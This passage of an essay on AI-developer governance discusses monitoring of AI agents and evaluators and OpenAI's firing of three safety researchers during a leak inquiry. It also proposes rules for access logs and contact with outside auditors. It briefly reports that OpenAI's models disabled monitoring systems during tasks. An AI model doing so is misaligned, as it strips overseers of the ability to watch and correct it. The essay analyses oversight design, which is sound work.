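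In February this was only a plan. The gap METR found in Anthropic's agent monitoring a month later suggests that the records were still some way from covering everything. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic has built since.

OpenAI has concentrated on monitoring its models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that, when it replayed the records of the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, but a replay is easier than live monitoring because the monitor's developers already know what went wrong. OpenAI has also disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The records therefore must be stored where the models can't reach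 them.

There are good reasons to watch people as well. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of installing a recording device in a conference room used by executives. He is also accused in court documents of using an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel to Saudi Arabia, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), relaying a Reuters report. Without access logs, a developer would struggle to investigate an accusation like this.

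Reuters' sources also said that much of OpenAI's code was in one shared repository, where staff could read technical details of projects unrelated to their work, and that researchers often changed some internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI says its most sensitive projects are in separate, restricted systems. But anyone who can change a testing tool unnoticed may be able to change a score, so logging those changes would protect the evaluations as well as the company's secrets.

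Restricting access is less intrusive than monitoring, because the company doesn't need to watch people who can't open the file. But it also means fewer people can notice problems. The engineer who noticed that the model began 212 attempts while the results file held only 200 was able to because she could see both counts.

Anthropic's plan to search the same records for human and AI insiders creates another problem. Logging everything AI agents do raises few of the objections that apply to logging staff, but an agent's log includes what people typed to it. If an evaluator asks Claude on her work computer whether leaving out the 23 breaks company policy, and how to report it anonymously, her question may go into the archive that her employer searches for concerning behavior.

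### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Mikita Balesni had worked on evaluations of whether models act against their developers' intentions, Tomek Korbak had worked on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, and Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak, not checking whether anyone had biased a test.

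#### The leak inquiry

The best account of OpenAI's leak inquiry is a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks, the company told staff it was investigating a leak.

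OpenAI's security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Some of the researchers had set their messages to him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1.

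Korbak's work also required him to talk to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyze the logs. Korbak says the two communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack as well as on Signal.

Balesni had a different reason for being in contact with Greenblatt. He and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal that developers should agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't see, and Greenblatt had drafted a similar one. Balesni says OpenAI authorized him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his draft.

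#### OpenAI's account and the researchers' account

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9, in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct". A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

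All three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any such leak to The Information. Korbak wrote that a manager told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

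Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she was losing her job for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

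#### The open letter

On October 8 the researchers published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, asked the company for three things:

- to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for retreating from it
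- to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are thinking, and not to proceed with developments that reduce it further
- to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations

They said they had worked within the norms of the time. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was writing its policies as the work went on. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October, everyone at the company would have to guess what was allowed. They also mentioned a rumor about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

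OpenAI agreed with much of the letter. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post on thezvi blog, Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said it supported those requests whether or not it did. He also accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons to keep its evidence private. That is fair, since publicly accusing a former employee can be unkind to her and expensive for the company.

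#### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which policy they broke. It did not directly answer questions about the policies and circumstances, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The published accounts also do not establish how many other people OpenAI asked to unlock their phones or what would have happened to someone who refused.

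Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a real leak, overreacted to a setting on an app, or found an excuse to remove three critics. The messages disappeared, so they can't be used to clear Korbak or to prove OpenAI's case. A recorded channel for the METR investigation would have given both sides evidence. The case therefore supports keeping records of official work with outsiders. It gives little support to searching phones afterwards, which for the deleted chats could show only that the researchers had deleted something.

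#### Events since

On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. According to Constantin, they want to know what the three shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also cite a New York Times report that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time.

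OpenAI has not dropped METR, despite fears that it would. METR is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and the company has preliminarily agreed to a further METR test of its monitors, according to thezvi. METR has also hired Greenblatt.

It is harder to judge whether the dismissals have silenced anyone. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is close to the people concerned but also a party to the dispute, and nobody appears to have published a survey of OpenAI's staff. His claim is believable because the remaining staff know so little about which conversations could get them dismissed. Suppose an evaluator with $2 million in unvested shares would normally consult METR ten times a year, and now thinks each conversation carries a 1% chance of dismissal. By her estimate, she would have a nearly 10% chance of losing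 the shares over the year, an expected loss of about $190,000. She would be sensible to consult METR less often, even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for dismissing her colleagues. A strict rule would deter her less, provided she understood it.

### Studies of monitored workers

Research on workplace monitoring supports both views. *Cleaning House* (Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants in five chains that installed software to detect staff theft from suspicious patterns in sales records, such as a waiter often cancelling bills after customers had paid. Because the restaurants installed the software at different times, the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. An early draft reported that identifiable theft fell by about 22% and revenue rose by about 7%. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently,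 not from restaurants replacing them.

Ethan Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, found that privacy raised output at a huge mobile phone factory in China. Observers who worked undercover on the production lines learned that workers knew faster ways to do their jobs but hid them when managers were looking, because explaining an unofficial method was more trouble than following the official one. When Bernstein put curtains around some lines, output on those lines rose by 10% to 15%.

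The two results can be reconciled because both companies kept records of the work itself. The restaurants monitored transactions, and the factory kept counting finished phones while the curtain hid how workers talked and experimented. The equivalent for an evaluation team would be to record every test attempt and every change to a scoring rule, but to let evaluators argue about a puzzling result without being monitored.

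Monitoring may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Chase Thiel and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 American employees, in which monitored staff were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and steal office equipment. Companies may simply monitor staff they distrust, so the researchers gave another 200 employees tasks with an opportunity to cheat and told half of them that they were being monitored. That half cheated more and felt less responsible for their behavior. The effect was weaker among people who felt that their employer treated them fairly.

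An evaluator may take more professional pride in her work than someone doing a short task for a researcher, so the effect may not be the same size for her. But much of her work depends on conscience, because no log can show whether she would have found a dangerous capability if she had tried for another day.

Across many workplaces, the average effects of monitoring look small. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found a slight increase in stress and no evidence that monitoring improved performance.

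None of these studies measured whether monitored staff stop reporting dangers, which is the critics' main fear. Counting reports at one developer would not help much, because a team of 30 evaluators files so few. An anonymous survey like Boeing's would be more informative, especially if it included questions about whether evaluators had recently decided against consulting a colleague or an outsider, and why.

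### Who reads the records, and about whom

A developer can archive nearly all of its evaluators' communications and read very few of them. The important decision is who can open the archive. An evaluator's manager who can open it has another way to put pressure on her. The internal audit team would be a better choice to handle questions about test results, since it reports to the board. Security staff need some access to investigate leaks, but someone outside their department could approve each search. The system should also keep a log that shows the board who searched for what.

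Developers should also limit the purposes of a search. An investigator who has evidence of a leaked score should look for messages about that score, not read through an employee's complaints about executives. A developer could publish a short list of permitted purposes, such as reconstructing a test result or tracing a specific leak, and forbid searches to find out who made an anonymous report. Without that ban, a search of the archive could identify staff who used the anonymous reporting channel that California's SB 53 requires of large developers.

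The developer should not monitor any of its evaluators' messages to lawyers, regulators or the hotline. Someone could then leak secrets while claiming to consult a lawyer, but the developer can accept that risk and still protect its most valuable information by restricting who can copy it.

#### A written route to outside evaluators

Korbak wants developers to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, and Anthropic has partly done so. When it announced in October that METR staff would get "employee-like access", it told employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories such as model architectures. An evaluator there can tell that they may discuss the number of attempts per task with METR but not the model's internal design.

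OpenAI's November terms for Apollo, as Boise State Public Radio reported them, are more cautious because they include a pre-approved list. For an evaluator who isn't on the list and is worried about her manager, bringing OpenAI into the conversation amounts to having a compliance officer monitor it. Wang has said she fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

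A good written rule would name the outside organizations, list the topics staff may not discuss with them, and specify which app to use. It should also provide for correction rather than dismissal when an evaluator reveals too much and reports it the same day, because evaluators who expect to be dismissed will keep quiet about their mistakes.

The hard part is deciding whether to record these conversations. Without a record, nobody can settle a later dispute, as OpenAI's case shows, but evaluators will be less candid if their employer can read what they say. One compromise would be for the outside organization to hold a sealed copy. It could open the relevant messages only if someone made a specific accusation, and then show them to a neutral third person, such as a retired judge. Both the developer and the evaluator would have to trust that person, because the developer's secrets and the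 evaluator's job would be at stake. This would be slower than unlocking a phone, but a few more days would be acceptable because OpenAI already spends weeks investigating leaks.

#### Monitoring executives too

Monitoring only the evaluators would often leave out what others asked them to do. If a manager phones an evaluator to ask for a lower score and she then writes to a colleague, "let's go with one attempt", the archive would contain only her message, and she would look solely responsible. Rules on message retention and approved channels should therefore apply to everyone who can influence a result or a release, including product leaders, the chief executive and directors.

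FINRA's Rule 3110 addresses part of this problem by generally barring supervisors from supervising their own activities, reporting to people they supervise, or having those people set their pay. It makes an exception for firms too small to comply. An AI developer that followed the rule could not let the chief executive's own staff review his messages. The board committee could instead have an outside law firm read only his messages about safety tests and release dates.

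Executives will object that their messages also cover mergers, lawsuits and negotiations with governments. Evaluators could object that their phones contain private information. The developer can address both objections by limiting searches to messages about specific tests and by not searching personal devices unless there is good evidence that someone used them to break a rule.

Even if a developer retained every message, it would have no record of what executives say to one another in person. It therefore needs minutes of the release decision that list who attended, which scores they saw, who objected and why the release went ahead. In the 40-task test, the minutes would show whether the executive who approved the launch had seen the figure of 23.
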